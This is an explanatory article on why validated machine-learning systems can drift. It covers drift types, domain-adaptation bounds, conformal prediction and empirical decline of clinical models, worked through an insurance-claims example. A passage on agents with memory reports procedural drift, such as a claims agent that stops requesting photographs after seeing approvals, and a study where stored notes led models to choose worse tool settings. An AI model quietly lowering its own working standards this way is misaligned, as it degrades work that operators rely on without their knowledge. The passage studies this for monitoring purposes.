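# Why learned systems cannot be guaranteed to keep behaving as validated, and how drift is detected and managed

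## What validation shows and what counts as drift

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training runs past cases through the model and adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the known right answers. Insurers use such systems to route claims, hospitals to read scans, and banks to spot fraud. Before relying on one, an organisation validates it by testing whether it meets stated requirements under stated conditions. When the conditions or the system later change, someone must judge whether the test result still holds. Drift is a lasting change in the system's behaviour, its performance or the conditions it works under.

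A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, much as a student can memorise the answers to last year's exam. Makers therefore hold some cases back from training and count the model's mistakes on those. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) stresses that makers infer the error on future cases from this test rather than measure it. The inference requires an assumption linking the test cases to future ones, usually that both come from the same source.

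### A model that sorts insurance claims

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. A model reads each claim and either releases it for immediate payment or refers it to an adjuster, an employee who examines claims. A claim's label is the correct route, meaning the one a senior adjuster would choose after reading the whole file. The makers trained the model on last year's claims, except for 2,000 chosen at random and held back to test it. The model misrouted 100 of those 2,000, an error rate of 5%. Now that the model is in use, staff audit 100 randomly chosen claims each day, so the insurer learns the labels for a tenth of its claims.

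The 5% error rate is an estimate from 2,000 claims, so the true rate may differ. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.0049, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. If the makers repeatedly drew a fresh random 2,000 claims from the same pool and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true error rate for the pool.

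A cruder calculation avoids the previous one's approximation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, and *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) gives the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true one, where n is the number of test cases. For 2,000 claims and δ = 0.05, that margin is 3 percentage points, which widens the range to 2% to 8%. Both calculations require the test claims to be independent draws from one distribution, which gives the probability of each possible claim and its right answer. They also require the makers to have settled on the model without looking at the test claims.

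The interval therefore accounts for chance in which claims were sampled. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent, and shows that the second needs a wider interval. For the insurer, 5% is the result on the 2,000 claims, while the range of 4% to 6% applies to other claims from last year's distribution.

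It leaves out a good deal:

- Claims that resemble each other. If 300 of the 2,000 come from a single hailstorm, they carry less information than 300 unrelated claims. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) warns of the same thing with consecutive frames from one video. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) treats error bars of this simple kind as a lower limit, because in its experiments they came out too narrow.
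- Selection. If the makers tried 20 versions and kept the one with the fewest errors on those 2,000 claims, part of its lead is luck. *Fidelity Probes* points out that a separate interval for each version does not add up to a valid statement about all of them.
- Next year's claims. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to any distribution except the one the sample came from.

The last omission matters most to anyone running the system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts two definitions from international standards that show this gap. Validation confirms that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, while reliability is the ability to perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A held-out test is evidence for validation, but it is evidence for reliability only if the conditions last.

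Validation results may fail to carry over even between places. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from chest X-rays at the hospital where it was trained, but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, although the ranking of models often does. An insurer can therefore probably rely more on a finding that model A beats model B than on a figure such as 5%. A validation record should state its operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs, places, users and tools for which the result is meant to hold.

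### Randomness and non-stationarity

Randomness by itself does no harm. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) uses a coin as its simplest example. Nobody can predict the next flip, but the process stays the same from flip to flip, so its probabilities can be estimated as precisely as needed from a long enough record. The daily audit works the same way. At a constant error rate of 5%, an audit of 100 claims finds five errors on average, and between one and nine on about 97% of days. A rise from two errors on Monday to nine on Tuesday is therefore consistent with a stable system.

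A non-stationary environment is one whose probabilities change over time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) represents this by giving each moment t its own distribution D_t. Classical machine learning assumes that D_t stays the same throughout training, testing and use. The paper defines drift as a difference between the distributions at different times, and shows that this amounts to a statistical dependence between the data and time. For example, the environment is non-stationary if knowing that a claim arrived in March helps an analyst predict what sort of claim it is or how it should be routed.

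Making a system deterministic does not prevent drift. The insurer's model could always return the same route for the same claim and still get worse. If repair prices double, some claims that used to qualify for immediate payment should now go to an adjuster, but the model would keep paying them immediately. Conversely, a language model that picks its words partly at random can have a reliable validated error rate, provided that the tasks and the way it picks words stay the same.

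Researchers disagree on whether seasonal change counts as drift. Read and Žliobaitė do not count a predictable cycle, since hotter summers and colder winters are part of the process. Hinder and colleagues count the return of an old distribution as one form of drift, alongside abrupt changes, smooth incremental ones, and gradual ones in which old and new cases mix for a while. For an operator, the practical answer depends on the test data. If the 2,000 held-out claims span a whole year, the average error rate already includes the January rush of burst pipes, although January's own error rate may still differ from 5%. If they all date from June, January is a change that nobody validated the model for.

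### Three kinds of drift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the model misroutes 4% of motor claims and 9% of home claims, and that last year's mix was 80% motor and 20% home. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. The insurer then buys a home-insurance business, and the mix becomes half motor and half home. The overall error rate rises to 6.5%, outside the validated interval, though the model, the rules and the error rate for each type of claim have not changed. A shift can also be harmless or even reduce the error rate, which would fall to 4.25% if 95% of claims were motor.

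Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, the insurer might decide that an adjuster must inspect every burst-pipe claim above a certain sum. The claims look the same as before, but if 3% of all claims fall under the new rule and the model used to release them correctly, its error rate rises from 5% to 8% as soon as the rule takes effect.

The two can occur together. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a further type, prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose 1% of honest claims and 10% of fraudulent claims are made without receipts on a brand-new policy. When 2% of all claims are fraudulent, about 17% of claims with that pattern are fraudulent. When fraud reaches 10% of all claims, about 53% of claims with that pattern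 are fraudulent. The best route for them changes from payment to referral, even though neither honest nor fraudulent claimants have changed their habits.

Behavioural drift is a change in what the system itself does when given comparable tasks. To look for it, the insurer can run the same 2,000 held-out claims through the system again and compare the answers with the baseline, the record of behaviour at validation. If 60 answers differ, the system has changed, even if its error rate is still 5% because 30 answers are newly right and 30 are newly wrong.

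The literature uses these terms loosely, so readers have to check what each source means by them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which includes covariate shift. NAIC (2023), the association of US state insurance commissioners, defines "model drift" in its model bulletin as the decay of a model's performance over time. By that definition, the harmless shift towards motor claims is not drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" to mean that an AI system strays from its goal, which can happen partway through a single task.

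### Frozen models, retrained models and agents with memory

The kinds of drift that can occur depend on what the operator allows to change. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at validation. If the software around it also stays the same, its behaviour cannot drift, and any decline in performance comes from changes in the claims it receives or in the correct answers to them.

Many organisations retrain instead, for example every month on recently audited claims. Retraining may repair the damage from concept drift, but each version is a new model, and the interval of 4% to 6% was calculated for the old one. The insurer could try to validate the training procedure once, to cover every model it will produce, but *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) explains why this takes so much data. The simple test splits the data into separate batches, trains a model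 on all but one case in each, and tests it on that case. An insurer with 100,000 labelled claims, whose procedure trains on 20,000, gets only four trials. The paper proves that in certain settings no test that treats the procedure as a black box can do much better without further assumptions.

The third, newer arrangement involves agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. Many agents store notes from earlier work and read them back later. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes the usual design as a frozen model with a growing external file. The model's numbers stay fixed, but its behaviour can change as the text it is given changes. Suppose the insurer's claims agent notes that adjusters approved three roof claims without photographs, and some weeks later it has stopped asking for photographs. *Governing Evolving Memory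 in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of change procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working until it becomes routine.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) showed that stored notes alone can have this effect. The researchers gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant notes about the user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels. They then checked whether the models chose worse settings for their tools, such as a quick data check where the task needed a thorough one. When the notes expressed a leaning like this, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings got worse, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke as much drift as possible, so the results show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates in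 ordinary use.

Agents vary from run to run, so a definition of behavioural drift needs a threshold. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between two runs of the unchanged agent. The paper treats an agent as a model, an external state (its role description, memories and standing rules) and a protocol for the task. In its tests of compliance with workplace rules, rerunning the same agent changed the compliance rate by less than one percentage point. Replacing only the model changed the rate by 3.3 points for one pair of models and by 0.7 for another, which is within the variation between runs. Good test scores for the new model would not have ruled out drift, because a model can perform well and still behave differently from its predecessor.

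### Three claims that need different evidence

People often conflate three claims about drift: that a system's later behaviour cannot be guaranteed unconditionally, that some drift will occur, and that organisations should therefore aim to detect it.

The claim about guarantees is a matter of logic, so a survey of deployed models could neither confirm nor refute it. Past cases cannot justify a conclusion about unseen ones without some further assumption, a point Nickel traces to David Hume and, for machine learning, to David Wolpert's 1996 work. The core of the proof is that no test on past cases can distinguish between two possible futures that agree on all of those cases but differ on the next one. The claim does not rule out guarantees with conditions attached.

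Whether drift will occur is an empirical question that the lack of a guarantee doesn't settle. An insurer's claims might stay stable for ten years even though nobody could have promised that they would. The evidence has to be dated measurements of the same system on labelled data, over a period long enough to distinguish drift from daily noise, and from systems that weren't chosen because they had failed. Much of the evidence people cite falls short of this. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists ageing patients, worn machinery and new sources of pollution, which are good reasons to expect change but don't show how much to expect. Read and Žliobaitė found very little literature showing which kinds of drift occur in practice. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, but the workflows were simulated, so the result depends on the simulation's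 assumptions.

The recommendation to aim at detection is a practical judgement, and it leaves most of its argument unstated. Saria and Subbaswamy list preventing failures, identifying them and repairing them as separate tasks, and they favour building models in advance to withstand the environmental changes their makers can foresee. The insurer could also limit the damage without detecting anything, by sending every claim above a fixed sum to an adjuster whatever the model's output. Choosing among these options requires evidence about what a misrouted claim costs, whether the insurer can reverse it, what an audit costs and how soon its result arrives. The timing alone can decide the choice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields labels come late or incomplete. If the insurer's audit results took 60 days to come back, a rise in the error rate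 from 5% to 8% would have misrouted an extra 1,800 claims before the first results showed the rise.

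## Working out which promises survive a change in conditions

The insurer wants to know how far its model's 5% error rate could rise next year. That depends on how the two years are related. Theorists have worked out which assumptions about this relationship guarantee a limit on the increase, and which popular ones don't.

### A ceiling on the new error rate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. It covers systems that choose between two answers, as the insurer's does. It also refers to a class of rules, meaning all the rules that training could have produced. The class might be every rule of the form "refer any claim above a certain sum", or every possible setting of a large model's adjustable numbers. For any rule in the class,

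new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The makers have already estimated the old error from held-out claims.

The distance d compares last year's claims with this year's by how often pairs of rules in the class disagree on them. The largest change in that frequency between the years, over all pairs, is ½d. Checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right, so the insurer can estimate d without labels. It pools equal numbers of old and new claims and trains a classifier to tell which year each came from. Strictly, the classifier must separate the years by where two rules disagree. If the best such classifier has accuracy a, ½d is 2a − 1, which is zero for guessing and one for a classifier that never errs. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes. Analysts therefore settle for a good one, which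 can lead them to underestimate d.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old error and new error any single rule in the class can reach. It is small if one rule could do well under both sets of conditions. Estimating it requires labels from the new conditions, which the insurer does not have at the start of the year.

The proof uses the rule that achieves λ, called the joint rule here. On new claims, the insurer's model can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new claims at most ½d more often than on old ones, and on old claims they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The model's error on new claims is therefore at most its error on old claims, plus the joint rule's errors on old and new claims (which sum to λ), plus ½d.

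The ceiling can be far above the actual error rate. When the insurer bought the home-insurance business, home claims rose from 20% to 50% of the total and the error rate rose from 5% to 6.5%. If the class contains two rules that disagree on every home claim and on no motor claim, ½d is 0.3. The model's own error rates in the two periods add up to 11.5%, so λ is at most that. Adding the original 5% error rate, ½d and λ gives a ceiling between 35% and 46.5%.

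Estimating d from samples raises the bound further. With n unlabelled claims from each period, the theorem adds 4√((2v ln 2n + ln(2/δ)) / n), where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a month of claims from each period (n = 30,000) and δ = 0.05, this adds 12 percentage points for single cut-off rules, whose v is 1, and 35 points for a class with v = 10. For a large neural network, it adds more than 100%. The bound is therefore unlikely to give an operator a usable number. It is more useful as a list of conditions that must hold, of which only the one on λ cannot be checked in advance.

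### Why similar inputs and a shared rule are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a good model can become a bad one even if the inputs look alike in both years and the right answer for each input stays the same. An operator who can't estimate λ therefore can't rely on those two conditions instead.

Their example uses points on a line, which can stand for the sums claimed. Suppose the model can only apply a cut-off, releasing claims up to some sum and referring larger ones. Last year's claims were for odd sums from £1 to £1,999, in equal numbers, and all of them should have been released. This year's claims are for even sums from £2 to £2,000, and all of them should be referred.

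The share of claims between any two cut-offs differs by at most one in 1,000 between the two years, so ½d is 0.001. Both years also follow the same labelling rule, "release odd sums and refer even ones", so the right answer for a given amount has not changed. Each year has a cut-off that routes all its claims correctly. But any cut-off that got all of last year's claims right must be at £1,999 or higher, and it misroutes at least 999 of every 1,000 new claims, while an alarm that compared the spread of amounts would detect almost no change.

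Here the bound correctly allows for an error of up to 100%. No cut-off does well in both years, so λ is 0.999 and the ceiling on the error is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999, or 100%.

The theorem extends the example from cut-offs to every learning method. Suppose this year has two possible versions, one in which every even-sum claim needs referral and one in which every even-sum claim should be released. Last year's labelled claims and this year's unlabelled claims are the same in both, so no method can tell the versions apart. Any answer a method gives for an even-sum claim is right in one version and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two versions therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because for any sample sizes there is a version of the year in which the method has at least an even chance of doing no better than a coin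 toss.

Real claims don't alternate like this. The paper's broader point is that the shared-rule assumption carries very little information when possible inputs far outnumber the samples. No two claim files are identical, so the insurer never sees the same input in both years, and any pattern of labels would be consistent with a shared rule. The assumption is useful only when combined with another, such as that similar claims usually have the same right answer.

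A low λ isn't enough by itself either. A motor insurer that starts selling home insurance may well have a rule in its class that handles both, but many rules suit motor claims, and the motor claims can't show which of them also suits home claims. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that with a low λ and a shared labelling rule, but without similar inputs, any method can again have an error rate of 50%. Similar inputs and a low λ are enough together, and the shared labelling rule then adds nothing.

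The paper also examines a popular repair, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose an insurer's claims last year were spread evenly from £0 to £10,000, and this year's all fall between £9,000 and £10,000. Last year, claims between £7,000 and £9,000 should have been referred and all others released. If the model refers every claim above a single cut-off, the best cut-off for last year is £7,000, which misroutes only the top tenth of claims. If claims above £9,000 should still be released, that cut-off misroutes every claim this year, and reweighting corrects them all. If they should now be referred, the old cut-off routes every claim correctly, and reweighting causes the model to misroute them all. The insurer can't tell which case it is in without labels for this year's claims.

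### What the theorems assume

The theorems' most important assumption is that the method has no labels from the new conditions. In the example of odd and even sums, the insurer would get such labels from its first daily audit, which would find nearly every claim misrouted. The theorems therefore limit what the insurer can promise on 1 January about the coming year, but not how well it can correct its errors once labels arrive. Retraining has its own limit when conditions keep changing.

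These are also worst-case results, meaning that each method fails on some labelling that fits the data. A maker can use knowledge of insurance to rule out the strange labellings, but may need a great deal of it. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes a shared labelling rule, a very close relationship between the old and new inputs, and a small class containing a perfect rule for the new conditions. Even then, the number of cases a method needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the new conditions, which often cost much less to collect than labelled ones.

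### Promises about a stated set of changes

A promise is easier to prove when it specifies the changes it covers. The insurer's model misroutes 4% of motor claims and 9% of home claims. If only the mix of the two changes, the overall error rate cannot exceed 9%, whatever the mix, and it stays at or below 6.5% if home claims make up no more than half. The promise lapses if the error rate for either type of claim changes, as it would for home claims under a new inspection rule for burst pipes.

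*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a more general guarantee of this kind, by Cauchois and colleagues, for systems that give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. If the new distribution is within a stated distance of the old one, the maker can choose a safety margin in advance that keeps the share of sets missing the right answer below a target. Choosing the distance is the hard part, because data from the old conditions don't show how much the new ones will differ.

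Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem round. The operator chooses the worst performance it would accept, and the method finds the smallest change in conditions that would produce it. If P is the old distribution and y is the highest acceptable average cost, the stability of the system is

I(y) = the minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all distributions Q under which the average cost is at least y

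KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. A manager can usually say what error rate or loss would be intolerable, even if they have no idea what KL divergence would be plausible.

Suppose the insurer has a second model that misroutes 4.5% of motor claims and 7% of home claims. On last year's mix, both models have an error rate of exactly 5%. The insurer will tolerate 6.5%. The current model reaches that limit when home claims hit 50% of the total, which gives a stability of 0.22. The second model reaches it only at 80%, which gives a stability of 0.83. The second model therefore stays within the limit under a much larger change in the mix, a difference that the average error rates did not show.

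Differences like this appear in practice. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare services. The models were almost equally accurate on other 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

The score depends heavily on which changes the analyst allows. The 0.22 applies when only the mix of motor and home claims changes. If the insurer allows any change that makes misrouted claims more common, including a change in which answers are right, the score for the same limit falls to about 0.002. The measure also leaves out anything that never occurred under the old conditions. If the insurer starts covering pets, the KL divergence is infinite no matter how badly the model handles those claims. The further the limit lies above the normal cost, the more the estimate depends on rare, expensive cases. Namkoong and colleagues proved that,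 for costs with long tails, no estimator can avoid the resulting loss of precision.

Other guarantees cover single answers. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that certifies an answer only when all the rules in its class that fit the training data agree, and otherwise abstains. Its certified answers are correct under any new distribution, provided the true rule belongs to the class. That condition fails in the example of the odd and even sums, where the true rule isn't a cut-off and last year's claims could not have revealed it. Every cut-off that fits last year's data releases claims up to £1,999, so a learner limited to cut-offs would certify release for 999 of the 1,000 new sums and be wrong each time.

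### Conditions that switch between known states

Some environments move back and forth between a few states, or regimes. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies the case of two, calm and crisis. Let π be the share of training data from crises and p the chance that a calm period gives way to a crisis in the next one. Starting from calm,

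expected error next period − average error in training = (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

For the insurer, a crisis might be a week of storms. Suppose storm weeks supplied 5% of last year's claims, and the model misroutes 4% of claims in calm weeks and 24% in storm weeks. Its overall error rate is then 5%. If the chance of a storm next week is 20%, the expected error rate is 8%, and the formula gives the difference of 0.15 × 20 = 3 percentage points. The gap would vanish if storm weeks had supplied 20% of last year's claims, but the error rate at validation would then have been 8%.

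Poudel uses this identity to show that the gap is at most |p − π| × (½d + λ), where d and λ now compare the two regimes. If the training data come entirely from calm periods, some pairs of possible crises look identical in training, and no method can guarantee an expected excess error below p × ½d in both, however much calm data it has.

Using the ceiling requires a forecast of p. Poudel tested this on ten stock-market indices from 2000 to 2025, training models on eight years of data at a time and applying them to the next two. When Poudel set p to the true share of crisis days in those two years, the penalty |p − π| × ½d had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the actual gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap is calculated using the same crisis share. With p estimated from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.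 A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, so the difficulty was predicting when crises would come.

### A guarantee that makes no assumption about the future

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no forecast of this kind. The system gives a prediction set, which is meant to contain the right answer. For a claim, the set could contain "release", "refer", both or neither. Coverage is the share of claims whose set contains the right route.

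Ordinary conformal prediction scores how badly each possible answer fits the model's output. It then includes every answer that scores below a threshold, chosen so that most right answers in past cases would have passed. This guarantees the intended coverage if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drift breaks that condition, so the adaptive version keeps moving the threshold. After each claim it applies the rule

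α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. Lowering the working level α_t makes the sets larger, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With those values, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee holds because α_t can't move far outside the range from zero to one. If it drops below zero, the set includes every answer, so misses stop and α_t rises again. If it rises above one, the set is empty, so every claim is a miss and α_t falls. These limits keep the ratio of hits to misses close to nine to one. If α_t starts at 0.1, the average miss rate over the first T claims lies within 181/T of the target. The argument doesn't depend on where the claims come from, so it holds even if an adversary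 chooses them.

Gibbs and Candès also tested the method on real data, using it to predict the volatility of share prices, and compared it with a version that kept the level fixed. Over two-year stretches, the fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They chose the four stocks in their main results from twelve because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all twelve.

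The method needs a label, the right answer, at every step. The insurer learns the right answer for 100 audited claims a day, so T counts audited claims, and narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes 18,100 of them, or 181 days. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder case where the system sees the right answer only when it requests it instead of making a prediction.

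### What a long-run average leaves open

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for without assumptions about the data. It is a weak guarantee for someone responsible for a particular week. By the same argument as before, the miss rate over any stretch of L audited claims is within 202/L of the target. The sets could therefore miss the right route for 39% of one week's audited claims, or 17% of one month's, without breaking the guarantee.

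Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of one group. If the prediction sets cover every motor claim but only half of home claims, and home claims are a fifth of the total, overall coverage is still 90%.

Worse, a system can meet the target without using any information from the claims. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that it could give the full set of answers 90% of the time and the empty set the other 10%. The insurer would get "release or refer" for nine claims in ten and no answer for the other. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example for numerical predictions, in which the system uses the widest possible interval most of the time and the narrowest for the rest. Adaptive conformal inference isn't designed to do this, but a useless system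 can also meet its coverage guarantee, so the operator has to track the size of the sets as well.

Bastani and colleagues tighten the promise by requiring the right coverage within each group the operator names, and separately for each threshold the system uses. The full-or-empty trick fails this test because full sets have 100% coverage and empty sets have none. The results are still averages. The margin for a group also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its number of labelled cases, so it takes a long time to get a useful guarantee for a rare type of claim.

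Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, accept the criticism that the original method might reach its target through errors that cancel out. Their revised version runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have worked best recently, which lets them control performance over shorter periods.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. They require each case to be independent of the others, and analyse conditions that either change abruptly a limited number of times or drift smoothly. They add up how far the probability of coverage is from the target at each step, so a good week can't cancel out a bad one. Their method keeps this total close to the lowest any method could achieve. The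 total still grows with the number and size of the changes, which the insurer doesn't know in advance.

### From "no guarantee" to "will drift"

The impossibility theorems don't predict decline, and their proof shows why. A model that releases every even-sum claim is wrong about all of them in one version of the year and right about all of them in the other, and the theorems give no probability for either version.

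Anyone who claims that decline is likely has to say how often the bad conditions occur. Poudel's floor, p × ½d, includes this frequency as p. If calm and crisis differ so much that ½d is 0.9, the floor is 18 percentage points when the chance of crisis is 20%, 0.9 points when it is 1%, and zero if crises never come. The value of p has to come from records of how often conditions have changed.

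## Estimating how fast predictive models decline

The most quoted figure on model decline, that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with age, comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The figure is weaker evidence of how fast models decline than its fame suggests.

### What the 91% figure measures

Vela and colleagues collected 32 datasets, each covering several years: temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 shares. They tried four standard kinds of model on each: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one by one to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. This gave 128 model-dataset pairs.

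They then simulated 20,000 launches. Each simulation picked a random launch date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. That number of days is the model's age. The measure of decline was

relative error = mean squared error at that age / mean squared error at launch

A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs, or about 116 of 128, but don't state how large a rise had to be to count. The figure therefore doesn't measure how fast the models declined, since a pair whose error rose by a few percent over three years could count the same as one whose error tripled.

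The figure also isn't the share of models in use that fail. Airports and share prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and all the models predict quantities, whereas the insurer's model chooses between two routes. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model explained 70% to 90% of the variation at launch, and they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which may do the most harm. The study therefore covers fairly good models in fairly calm conditions.

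The differences between the pairs are more useful than the total. On one dataset, the neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs, the typical error barely moved but the spread of errors widened, so an average would not have shown the problem. When a weather model was trained on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell strongly over each year and peaked higher.

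Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that data drift can trigger but not fully explain. This conclusion needs qualifying, because a frozen model declines only when the cases or their right answers change, even if a plot of the data looks steady. Their comparison does show that the same change can badly degrade one model and leave another unaffected. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest one it was trained on. If the price grows steadily, the forest's predictions will eventually be too low, though a linear model may remain accurate.

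### Hospital models that rank well but misjudge the risk

Hospitals offer longer records, and their researchers measure a model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random patient who goes on to have the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a risk of 10% will have the event.

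A model can still rank cases correctly after its predicted risks have become inaccurate. Suppose an insurer refers every claim with a predicted fraud risk above 8%. Its model predicts risks of 10% and 20% for two kinds of claim whose true risks have fallen to 5% and 10%. The ranking is still right, but the insurer now refers both kinds when it should refer only the second.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), by Sharon Davis and colleagues, is the classic measurement. They built seven models to predict which patients would suffer a sudden loss of kidney function, using admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested them on the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, reports that the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the rate of kidney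 injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter by the end. All seven models did come to overstate the risk, and the error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

Complex models do not necessarily last longer than simple ones. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which plain logistic regression stayed better calibrated in later periods than the tree-based models.

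Calibration can worsen much more than it did for kidney injury. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. It predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% by the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions. The AUC showed no systematic decline.

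These models are old. More recent evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives each system's results at validation, in its first six months of use, and after that. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

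| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: deterioration of ward patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened well before ranking did, so an operator who watched only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. System D fits this pattern less well because its ranking worsened from the start. Some of the early loss may come from the switch to live data rather than from ageing. The change from the first six months to the later period is a cleaner measure of ageing, and the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.04 between those periods.

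Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more inputs were missing or arrived late, and that this decline was only weakly related to changes in patients' demographics. The correlation comes from four systems in a single organisation, but it suggests that an operator should check whether inputs arrive complete and on time, as well as whether the population has changed.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

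A well-known example of sudden change is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. If the number of alerts per patient had stayed the same, there would have been about 620 a day. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

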